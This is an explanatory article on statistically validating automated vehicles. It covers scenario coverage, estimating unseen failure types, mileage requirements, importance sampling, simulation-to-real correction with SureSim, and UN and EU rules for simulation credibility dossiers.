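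Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three values together, because it assumes that one or two values are enough to cause any failure. Suppose the worst values in the test plan for the braking car are a friction of 0.6, a speed of 15 metres per second and a brake delay of 0.1 s, and the next worst are 0.7, 14 metres per second and 0.05 s. With all three worst values, the car needs 20.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 20 m. If any one of them improves by a single step, the car stops in time. A set of tests can therefore include every pair of worst values, each in a different test, and the car will pass them all.

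These three parameters have 125 combinations, so a set of 40 tests must omit at least 85 of them. Covering every three-way combination of values takes at least 125 tests, which can still miss a failure that occurs only when four values are combined. The five values chosen for each parameter must also represent all the values between them.

### Matching a careful human driver

A developer can also argue that the car only has to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. Suppose such a driver takes 0.75 s to start braking. At 15 m/s, the car travels 11 m in that time and needs another 14 m to stop on a dry road. The driver couldn't stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, so the automated car may hit that pedestrian without failing the test, but it has to stop for one who steps out 30 m ahead.

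This gives the tester a limit on what to demand and supplies the definition of fault that adaptive stress testing lacked. Both depend on the model of the driver. A careful person would drive slower than 15 metres per second on visible ice, and would probably slow down for a child standing at the kerb, but a model consisting only of a reaction time and a braking force does neither.

The comparison also has to include situations that people find easy. Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Most drivers see the difference immediately. A car could match a careful human on a set of tests built around reaction times without ever having to tell these two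 situations apart.

### Recording until nothing new appears

Teams can use saturation to argue from data that their scenarios suffice. They record traffic, sort it into types of scenario, and stop when further driving yields no new types. If a type makes up a fraction p of all scenarios, the probability that it is still missing after n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a team needs about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing a type that occurs once in 1,000.

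*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) treats completeness as a coupon collector's problem, calculating how many scenarios it takes to see every known category plus one hypothetical new one. A neural network sorted the motorway recordings into 64, 128 or 253 categories. To be 95% confident of seeing them all, and a new one with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, a team would need 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253.

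The training set contained 9,841 scenarios. By this measure, the same recordings are complete when sorted into 64 categories but far from complete when sorted into 128. Finer sorting creates rarer categories, whose examples take longer to collect, while coarser sorting groups different situations together. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

The team had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, whereas motorway drivers mostly stay in their lane. Balancing was reasonable for training the network, but it means the required numbers do not translate directly into hours of driving.

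New types of scenario also have to be recognizable as new. Roßberg and colleagues criticize predefined tags because they can't be used to detect scenarios that no tag describes. Their own network has a similar problem, since it assigns each scenario to the most similar category it has. Its input is the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. A mattress on the road would appear in these data only as cars swerving, so the network would classify the scenario as some familiar kind of lane change.

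### Estimating what is missing

A team that has not reached saturation can still estimate how much it has yet to see. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If n events include N₁ types that occurred exactly once, the probability that the next event belongs to an unseen type is approximately

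N₁ / n.

With 10,000 events and 120 types seen once, this gives 1.2%. Each of the 120 events of those types would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. They make up 1.2% of all the events, and the next event has about the same chance of being of a new type.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the estimated quantity the missing mass, which is the total probability of all types absent from the sample. An estimate of 1.2% doesn't show whether there are a dozen unseen types or millions, or whether they are dangerous. At that rate, a fleet that meets a million events a day would meet about 12,000 events of unseen types on its first day, though most might be harmless.

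The estimate assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. If the 10,000 events all come from summer driving, the 1.2% applies to further summer driving, not to driving in January. The estimate also assumes that the categories are narrow enough to distinguish new types of event from old ones. If all the events fall into one broad category, no type occurs only once, and the estimate is zero.

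Seeing a type once also provides little experience of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that appear in the data fewer than a required number of times.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the idea to decide when to stop testing AI agents. They count only failures, and a failure is new if, for instance, none of the existing fixes would have prevented it. A tester who checks an ordinary estimate after every run and stops when it first drops below 1% is likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that, with a chosen probability, holds at every step at once, so the tester can check it as often as they like. The method still needs a person or an automated system to judge whether two failures are the same. In its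 basic form, it also needs test tasks drawn independently from the same distribution as the tasks the agent will meet in use, though an extension allows for a known difference between the two distributions.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but be unable to detect a person in a dark coat on an unlit road. The standard calls the coat and the darkness triggering conditions. It divides scenarios into four classes.

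| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | the system copes, and tests confirm it | the developer improves the system or restricts its use |
| Unknown | the system would cope, but nobody has checked | the developer has to discover them |

During development, the team tries to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and then make them harmless. Nobody can list them all, but Li and colleagues try to bound their combined probability. Discovering the scenarios is harder than making them harmless, and according to *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), existing methods did not help engineers identify and validate new triggering conditions.

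### The heavy tail

Koopman (2018) doubts that test driving and fixing the problems found can ever eliminate every scenario in that class. In a NASA presentation, he compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. After a billion miles of testing, each has had about 1,000 surprises.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The test has shown each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, and the test has shown only 1% of them. If the engineers fix all of these perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. A distribution like the second car's has a heavy tail, meaning that events that are negligible individually add up to a large share of the total risk.

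The missing-type estimate can distinguish the two cars. The first car will have practically no kinds of surprise that occurred only once, so its estimate will be close to zero. The second will have about 990 such kinds among its 1,000 surprises, so its estimate will be about 99%, which is correct. A developer can therefore check for a heavy tail instead of assuming one, provided the engineers sort the surprises into more specific categories than "perception error".

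Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, but he has since become more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that the number of edge cases is practically infinite, partly because ordinary things combine in new ways, and that training on an edge case does not always fix it. He also counts any mistake not caused by an equipment defect as an edge case. By that definition, edge cases will exist for as long as cars make such mistakes, so the definition can't be evidence for a heavy tail. The thousands of surprises that companies have collected could be evidence, but an outsider would need to know how many occurred only once.

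### Monitoring and restricted operation

Developers can reply that they don't need to find everything before release if they keep monitoring afterwards. A fleet drives much further than any test programme, and a surprise met by one car can lead to a fix for all of them. But this process is slow when the tail is heavy. Suppose every kind of surprise that Koopman's second car meets is fixed for good after its first occurrence. The fleet would still have to drive about 69 billion miles and meet 50,000 surprises to halve the rate of surprises. Monitoring is therefore a good answer if most surprises are harmless or if there are few kinds.

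Restricting the conditions in which a vehicle operates removes many kinds of scenario at once. A service that runs only in dry weather on mapped streets does not have to cope with icy mountain roads. But the conditions a car meets can differ from those it was designed for, as when a shower begins halfway through a journey. De Gelder and colleagues also make this distinction.

Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, breaks driving down into events, from routine to rare, and estimates the risk of each. Insufficient evidence about an event raises its estimated risk, which gives the company a reason to collect more, including before it expands into new conditions. This rule is sensible for the events Kodiak has listed, but it can't account for events nobody has listed, because they have no risk estimate to raise.

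Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants, whom a car can contact when its software is uncertain. Koopman regards this as an admission that the cars can't handle the tail alone, though he has no objection if the companies do it safely. The car has to detect that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. The assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That delay is fine for a car waiting in front of an odd-looking stop sign, but the braking car has less than three seconds before it stops or hits the obstacle.

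## Estimating how often the system will fail in use

A tester who has found a hundred scenarios in which the car crashes still doesn't know how often it will crash. That depends on how often those scenarios occur in the traffic the car will meet. Anyone deciding whether to release the car needs the crash rate to compare it with that of human drivers. The obvious way to get it is to drive the car on real roads and count the crashes.

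### Miles without a fatality

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that the death rate from their crashes is no higher.

Let F be the probability of a fatality in any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent. The cars then drive n miles without a fatality with a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ, which is practically e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, n has to be so large that cars with a rate of exactly F would get through without a fatality only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives

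n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatality.

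Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate, and to show that it is lower than that of human drivers.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Fatalities (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
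| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At the fatality rate of human drivers, it takes 8.8 billion miles to observe 96 deaths. The bottom row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement.

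Crashes are common enough to count, so a developer could obtain the smallest figure in the table in about a month. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low fatality rate, since a car could crash less often than human drivers but at higher speeds.

In a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock did not mention similar aerospace work, done almost 25 years earlier, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, Koopman called Kalra and Paddock's paper dated, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations. One limit is that the formula treats all miles alike, so 275 million miles on dry suburban streets would give the same result as 275 million miles in all weathers. The human benchmark also changes over time, and was 1.73 fatalities per 100 million miles in 1994.

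The arithmetic is still right, but whether that much driving is impractical depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years, though the public would be riding in the cars and walking in front of them throughout the test.

### Miles driven by an earlier version

These miles are evidence about the software version that drove them. Suppose the fleet of 100 test cars receives an update every month, so that each version drives about 1.8 million miles. If nobody dies, the same formula shows only that the version's fatality rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate.

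Adding up the miles driven by all twelve versions in a year measures only their average safety. If eleven versions are safe and the twelfth misses pedestrians at night, the yearly figure will still look excellent when the twelfth is released to the fleet. Engineers can sometimes argue that an update can't have affected safety, for instance because it changed only the passenger's screen. That argument is hard to make for a retrained neural network, because its behaviour may have changed in any situation. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying each change in performance statistically would take many millions of miles.

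A simulator can run the new version through a million short drives overnight. But if the car fails once in ten million drives, those million drives will probably contain no failure, and the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

### Simulating the rare cases more often

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in front of the tested car in one of every 100,000 drives, and the tested car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins. A million ordinary simulated drives would include about ten cut-ins, and the tested car would most likely get through all of them without crashing.

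Importance sampling is a statistical method that simulates such cases more often than they occur and then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. If x describes everything that varies in a drive, p(x) is the probability of x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, then the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where n is the number of simulated drives and the sum runs over those that ended in failure.

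In the example, the tester adds a cut-in to 10% of a million drives, and the car fails 1,000 times. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. The estimate is 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million drives. Ordinary simulation would need ten billion drives to produce as many failures.

With 1,000 failures, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 3% of the estimate. This doesn't include any error in p(x). If cut-ins really occur in 3 of every 100,000 drives, the estimate is a third of the true failure rate, and running more simulations would reduce the standard error without correcting this.

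This mistake is easy to make because recordings of traffic contain few examples of rare events. If the true frequency of cut-ins is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per drive, a tester who records 100,000 drives will see three on average, but will see one or none about 20% of the time.

Conditions that the test never simulates add nothing to the estimated failure rate. Suppose one drive in a million includes an emergency stop on ice, which the car always fails. These stops add 10⁻⁶ to the real failure rate, ten times the estimate from the cut-ins. A simulator without ice produces none of these failures, so weighting its results cannot correct the estimate.

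Conditions that the test simulates too seldom cause a subtler problem. Suppose the car also fails in ordinary driving, without any cut-in, once in ten million drives. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷. The test contains 900,000 ordinary drives, so there is a 91% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays at 10⁻⁷, half the true rate. If one does fail, its weight is about 1.1 and the estimate jumps to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, six times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many repetitions of the test is correct, but a tester who runs it once will usually get a figure that is too low, with no sign that the test missed a type of failure.

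### Accelerated testing with hostile traffic

In a longer drive with several other vehicles, the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product with one factor for every decision each driver makes. If there are 100 decisions and each factor is either 0.9 or 1.1, the weights can range from 0.00003 to almost 14,000, and a few drives may determine the entire estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) gives this variation as a reason many methods handle only short segments with few moving objects.

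Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that the other cars need to be hostile at only a few moments. They drive normally the rest of the time, so nearly all the factors equal 1.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those moments, which vehicle should act, what it should do, and with what probability. They rewarded the network for making the resulting estimate vary less. Most of a drive involves almost no danger and gave the network very little to learn from, so the team deleted the uneventful time steps from the training data and joined up the rest. In a simpler task, making the tested car crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Training on the remaining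 0.7% succeeded, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

They then tested a simulated car on a two-lane highway, in drives of 400 m. In normal traffic it crashed in 1.58 of every ten million drives. In the hostile traffic it crashed in 0.32% of drives, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in hostile traffic. The larger number follows from the kind of calculation Kalra and Paddock used. At 90% confidence, the tester needs (1.645 / 0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, which take 190 million drives at the normal-traffic rate.

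The team also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two tracks with virtual traffic around it. Estimating how often the car would fail took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each for normal traffic.

In one variant of the training, the network learned from the same traffic it was generating, and the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The training had appeared to succeed because crashes became much more frequent during it. The team noticed the error because it also had the result from normal traffic, which a tester who uses the method to avoid running 190 million drives will not have.

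Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the expected result is the same as in their model of normal traffic. They claim too much when they argue that results in this model can represent a car's safety in the real world because the model is built entirely from recorded driving. They varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left weather for later work. Accelerated testing reduces the work of computing the traffic model's crash rate by a factor of about 2,000, but it doesn't change the difference between that rate and the crash rate on the road.

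### Getting the traffic right

Much of the later work concerns p(x). Crashes come from unusually large departures from normal driving, and a traffic model can match everyday behaviour well while getting these wrong. Many models draw a driver's deviations from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), under which a deviation of more than five standard deviations in a given direction occurs only about three times in ten million. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares the Gaussian with a power law, which makes very large deviations more likely. In simulation, the Gaussian model significantly underestimated the crash rate, while the power law's rate did not differ significantly from the baseline.

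*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) describes a simulator built to reproduce the real rates, types and severities of crashes, and warns that people might drive differently around an automated vehicle. If drivers cut in more often because they expect the automated car to brake, recordings of human traffic will underestimate how often cut-ins happen, no matter how long the recordings are.

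*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts its traffic model because simulated crashes may not be as frequent as real ones. The simulated drivers make human errors, each with its own probability, and an optimization program changes these probabilities until each type of crash is about as common as in real crash statistics. The program assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This assumption holds only for small changes, so the program adjusts the probabilities slightly, runs the simulation again and repeats. Calibration of this kind uses the best available evidence about rare events. However, several combinations of errors could presumably produce the same crash totals, and an automated car might cope well with some of them and badly with others.

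The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the test to Autoware on an urban test track, where each test is a lap in randomly varied traffic. Autoware's estimated crash rate is roughly one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the paper's figure of 3 crashes per million miles for an average human driver. Even a mediocre traffic model is good enough to show that Autoware crashes more often than a human driver, because an error of a factor of three, or even thirty, would not reverse that conclusion. For a car about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of three could reverse it.

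*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator that guarantees, with a chosen confidence, how far its result can be from the true failure probability after a limited number of samples. Like the 3% in the example, this guarantee covers only error due to chance. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial self-driving truck system instead of an academic driving program. Adaptive stress testing and a generative model trained to produce failures both found failures in it, while ordinary random simulation found none. The paper does not estimate a failure rate from these searches.

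Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, use no traffic model. They start with 15-second recordings of 55,920 stretches of normal driving and 90 crashes, taken from a large American study of volunteers' everyday driving. They select 118 cases, including rare and risky ones, and weight them so that together they resemble the whole collection. A developer runs the system through the 118 cases, and the weighted result gives its risk as a multiple of human drivers' risk.

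Using recorded events avoids inventing frequencies, but the team had to exclude single-vehicle crashes because the radar data they needed describe other vehicles. They justify this by saying that people have such crashes mostly through errors like distraction, which automated systems avoid or reduce. That may be true, but if an automated car slid off an icy bend without involving another vehicle, its score would not reflect this.

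### Correcting a simulated rate with real trials

Weights correct for an unrealistic mix of cases, but they don't help when the simulated car passes a case that the real one fails. To correct for that, the tester needs matched pairs of runs, one simulated and one real.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to estimate how often a robot arm succeeds. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. The estimate is

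(mean of the simulated results) + (mean of real minus simulated results over the pairs).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. It then attempts 50 further trials both in simulation and in reality, succeeding 44 times in simulation (88%) and 36 times in reality (72%). The simulated success rate is 16 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 90 − 16 = 74%.

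Whether this improves on the 50 real trials alone depends on how the pairs disagree. The squared standard error is

s²_sim / N + s²_diff / n,

where N is the number of simulations, n the number of pairs, s²_sim the variance of the simulated results and s²_diff the variance of the differences within pairs. The simulated results contribute 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.00009, which is negligible. Eight more successes in simulation than in reality can come about in different ways. The simulator may be too optimistic in ten pairs and too pessimistic in two, or too optimistic in eight and right in all the others.

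| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 72% | 0.0635 | 60–84% |
| with simulation; 10 pairs differ one way, 2 the other | 74% | 0.0662 | 61–87% |
| with simulation; 8 pairs differ, all one way | 74% | 0.0527 | 64–84% |

When the disagreements go both ways, adding a thousand simulations makes the estimate slightly less precise than leaving them out. The two opposite disagreements cancel two others in the average, but all four add to the variance. When the simulator errs in only one direction, the 50 pairs give about as much precision as 73 real trials. Even unlimited simulations would only lower the standard error from 0.0527 to 0.0518, because the remaining error comes from the differences within the 50 pairs.

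The tester can also scale the simulated results down when they predict the real ones poorly, a technique called control variates. With ten disagreements one way and two the other, the best scaling would bring the standard error to about 0.060, but the tester must estimate that scaling from the same 50 pairs. In tests by Badithela and colleagues, the intervals from this technique could contain the true value less often than stated. SureSim's intervals are proven to hold for small samples.

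### What SureSim saved

The team tested a real robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, had to do the same with other objects. Each trial was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp.

A single pair is a noisy comparison, because moving an object by a centimetre can turn a success into a failure. The researchers therefore ran the simulated half of each pair from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the scores, which then correlated with the real scores at about 0.7. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, versus 0.187 with the real trials alone. The researchers estimate that simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%. For a second, more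 general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

These savings are modest, and one experiment showed none. When the second policy started from three easy positions, its average real score was 0.98 and the correlation fell to −0.05. The differences within pairs had a variance of 0.029, twice the 0.014 of the real scores, so simulation could only add noise. The method is less useful for systems that rarely fail because they give a simulator few real failures to predict.

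The result also depends on what counts as success. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also calibrates simulated results with a few paired real runs, notes that standard benchmarks often report success rates above 95% for grasping an object. When the robot had to grasp the correct part of the object, the best policy tested succeeded 80% of the time.

### Pairs from the conditions of use

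SureSim's proof requires that the tester draw all the cases, simulated and real, independently from the conditions in which the robot will work, and pick at random which to run in reality. Suppose the 50 pairs in the example all use ordinary cups, but a fifth of the cups in the customer's kitchen are glass, which the real robot always drops. The true success rate is then about 59%, which lies outside every interval in the table.

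When checking a simulator, it makes sense to start with the cases closest to the pass-or-fail limit rather than choose cases at random. But the simulator is wrong more often near that limit, so a correction based on those pairs of simulated and real results would be too large for the average case. The tester can weight the pairs, as in importance sampling, or keep a separate random set for the estimate.

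The requirement is hard to meet even in a laboratory. No large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from a different collection and removed those with no counterpart among the real ones. In the experiment with a correlation of 0.59, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects but 0.772 for the extra ones. The average real score was 0.825, which is 0.005 above the simulated score for the paired objects. Adding this correction to 0.772 gives an estimate of about 0.78, almost 0.05 below the real score. These figures are averages over 100 random draws from the trials, so an unlucky draw does not explain the gap. The extra objects were apparently harder, which lowered the estimate.

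### Pairs and rare failures

If a car fails once in ten million drives, 50 paired drives will almost certainly all pass in both simulation and reality. Every difference is then zero, so the formula gives a standard error of practically zero, which understates the uncertainty. Fifty pairs without a disagreement show with 95% confidence only that the simulator is wrong in less than about 6% of drives. To show in this way that it overlooks no more than 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, a tester would need 275 million paired miles, the same distance as without a simulator.

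*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that control variates and similar corrections estimate overall averages and are inefficient for discovering rare failures. It proposes using the pairs to choose the next scenario to run on the real system, so that the real trials reveal many different failures. This helps an engineer fix the car, but it does not estimate the average.

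A more practical way to estimate the rate is to measure separately how often a situation occurs and how often the system fails in it. For example, traffic recordings made without the tested car can show how often cut-ins occur, and track tests can show how often the car fails to handle one. If the car handles 59 staged cut-ins without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 5% of them. If cut-ins occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per drive, that limits failures from cut-ins to 5 in ten million drives. Showing the same limit through ordinary driving would take about six million drives without a failure. The staged cut-ins have to vary in speed and distance as real ones do, and the recordings have to contain enough cut-ins to estimate their frequency reliably. The tester also has to repeat the process for every other situation that contributes much to the total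 failure rate.

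## Showing an authority that the simulation can be trusted

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Its assessors did not build the manufacturer's simulator and can't repeat a million simulated drives, so they ask for a credibility assessment, a documented check that the simulation is good enough for the particular claim it supports.

### The two UN instruments

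On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, meaning the hardware and software that together do all the driving. The two regulations have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

The global regulation falls under a 1998 treaty. The *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, records that twelve parties voted for the regulation, including China, the EU and the United States. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, each country is expected to start putting all or part of the text into national law, and one that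 can't do so explains why in writing.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose parties recognize one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it enters into force around 30 January 2027 for every party that has neither objected nor announced that it won't apply the regulation yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the new rules to enter into force sooner, in roughly a month.

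Both instruments require a safety management system, a company's regularly audited procedures for controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, show that these test environments are credible, and combine the results in a safety case. After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events. A late amendment, UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs and models that produce a simulated result.

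Neither instrument relies mainly on fixed pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but did not specify how many tests would show this.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes the UN Regulation's requirements on coverage. Under these, the manufacturer explains which metrics and targets it used, and assessors check that the combined coverage of the simulated, track and road tests is sufficient for the claims in the safety case. The quoted paragraphs still include road tests, so they don't support Foretellix's conclusion that miles driven are not evidence.

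Combining the three kinds can hide a gap in validation. If no track test took place on ice, simulated drives can cover that condition on the list, although nobody has checked that the simulator models ice accurately.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. For the emergency brake, the main claim might be that the car stops for any stationary obstacle it could have detected in time. This depends on three narrower claims:

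1. The software detects the obstacle and commands full braking while at least 20 m of clear road remain.
2. The car then stops in time from 15 metres per second if friction is at least 0.7.
3. The car does not drive that fast on roads more slippery than this.

A simulation of braking supports only the claim about braking. Once a manufacturer has written out its safety argument, it can't easily present ten thousand simulated stops as evidence that the car detects obstacles or recognizes ice.

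### A dossier for the emergency brake

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) gives manufacturers and assessors in the EU voluntary guidance. Its credibility assessment covers the management and description of the models, verification, validation and a final judgment. A dossier for the braking claim could cover these topics as follows. The figures for the track tests are invented.

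**Intended use.** The manufacturer wants to simulate thousands of combinations of speed and friction that it can't all drive on a track. The stopping distance counts from the moment the software sends the brake command. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the same definition in a proposed American standard; for human drivers, the distance counts from when force is applied to the pedal. With a brake delay τ, the car needs

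vτ + v²/(2μg).

At 15 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and a delay of 0.1 s, the stopping distance is 17.9 m, which leaves 2.1 m of clear road.

**Assumptions and limits.** The model assumes a level road, tyres with a stated minimum tread and a constant brake delay. It contains no sensors, because the claim starts with the brake command. If detection were part of the claim, the dossier would also have to describe the sensor models. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) sets out what such a description should contain.

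For model management, the manufacturer records which versions of the tyre model, brake model and driving software produced each result, and who measured the input values and when. Otherwise, an assessor can't tell whether the ten thousand simulated stops came from the same version of the simulator that matched the track tests.

**Verification** checks that the program solves its equations correctly, whether or not those equations describe a real car. The formula gives 17.9 m, so a program that returns 17.1 m has a numerical error, here caused by a time step of 0.1 s. Where no formula exists, engineers can shorten the time step and see whether the result changes.

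**Validation.** The manufacturer sets a tolerance before comparing the simulator with real stops. A real stop may be at most 1 m longer than the simulated one. It may be up to 2 m shorter, because an error in that direction causes only false alarms. The team then drives five stops at each of four combinations of speed and friction.

| Speed and measured friction | Simulated distance | Longest real distance | Difference |
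|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 0.85 | 7.0 m | 7.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 10 m/s, 0.70 | 8.3 m | 8.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 15 m/s, 0.85 | 15.0 m | 15.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 15 m/s, 0.70 | 17.9 m | 18.6 m | 0.7 m |

All 20 stops are within the tolerance, but the error is largest in the hardest case, where the claim has the smallest margin. The five stops in that case show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such stops would exceed the tolerance, so an assessor would be right to ask for more evidence.

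If the simulator's error uses up the full metre of tolerance, 1.1 m of clear road remains in the hardest case. That margin covers a true road friction up to 0.04 below the measured value. If the measurement is less accurate than that, the manufacturer has to raise the friction limit in the claim.

The dossier names the people who built and ran the models and describes their training and experience. Someone outside the team then repeats part of the work, preferably including some stops the team did not choose. The authority can also order confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would allow these tests to be done in simulation too, within the scope and capability of the toolchain.

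The dossier ends with a list of conditions in which the simulation may not be used as evidence: speeds above 15 metres per second, friction below 0.7, slopes, tyres with more wear, or a different brake system. No track test in the dossier covers them.

### European rules and two other standards

The EU had rules for simulated evidence four years before the UN instruments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It includes criteria for assessing validation results from virtual toolchains, and defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

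Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the manufacturer chooses the comparable services and defines the acceptance criteria. The regulation offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation only as an example. Showing this rate with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Even 1,500 cars, the most cars of a single type that could be registered in the EU each year under the original scheme, would have to drive day and night for more than two years. Nobody can do that before approval, so the authority has to judge indirect evidence, including simulations.

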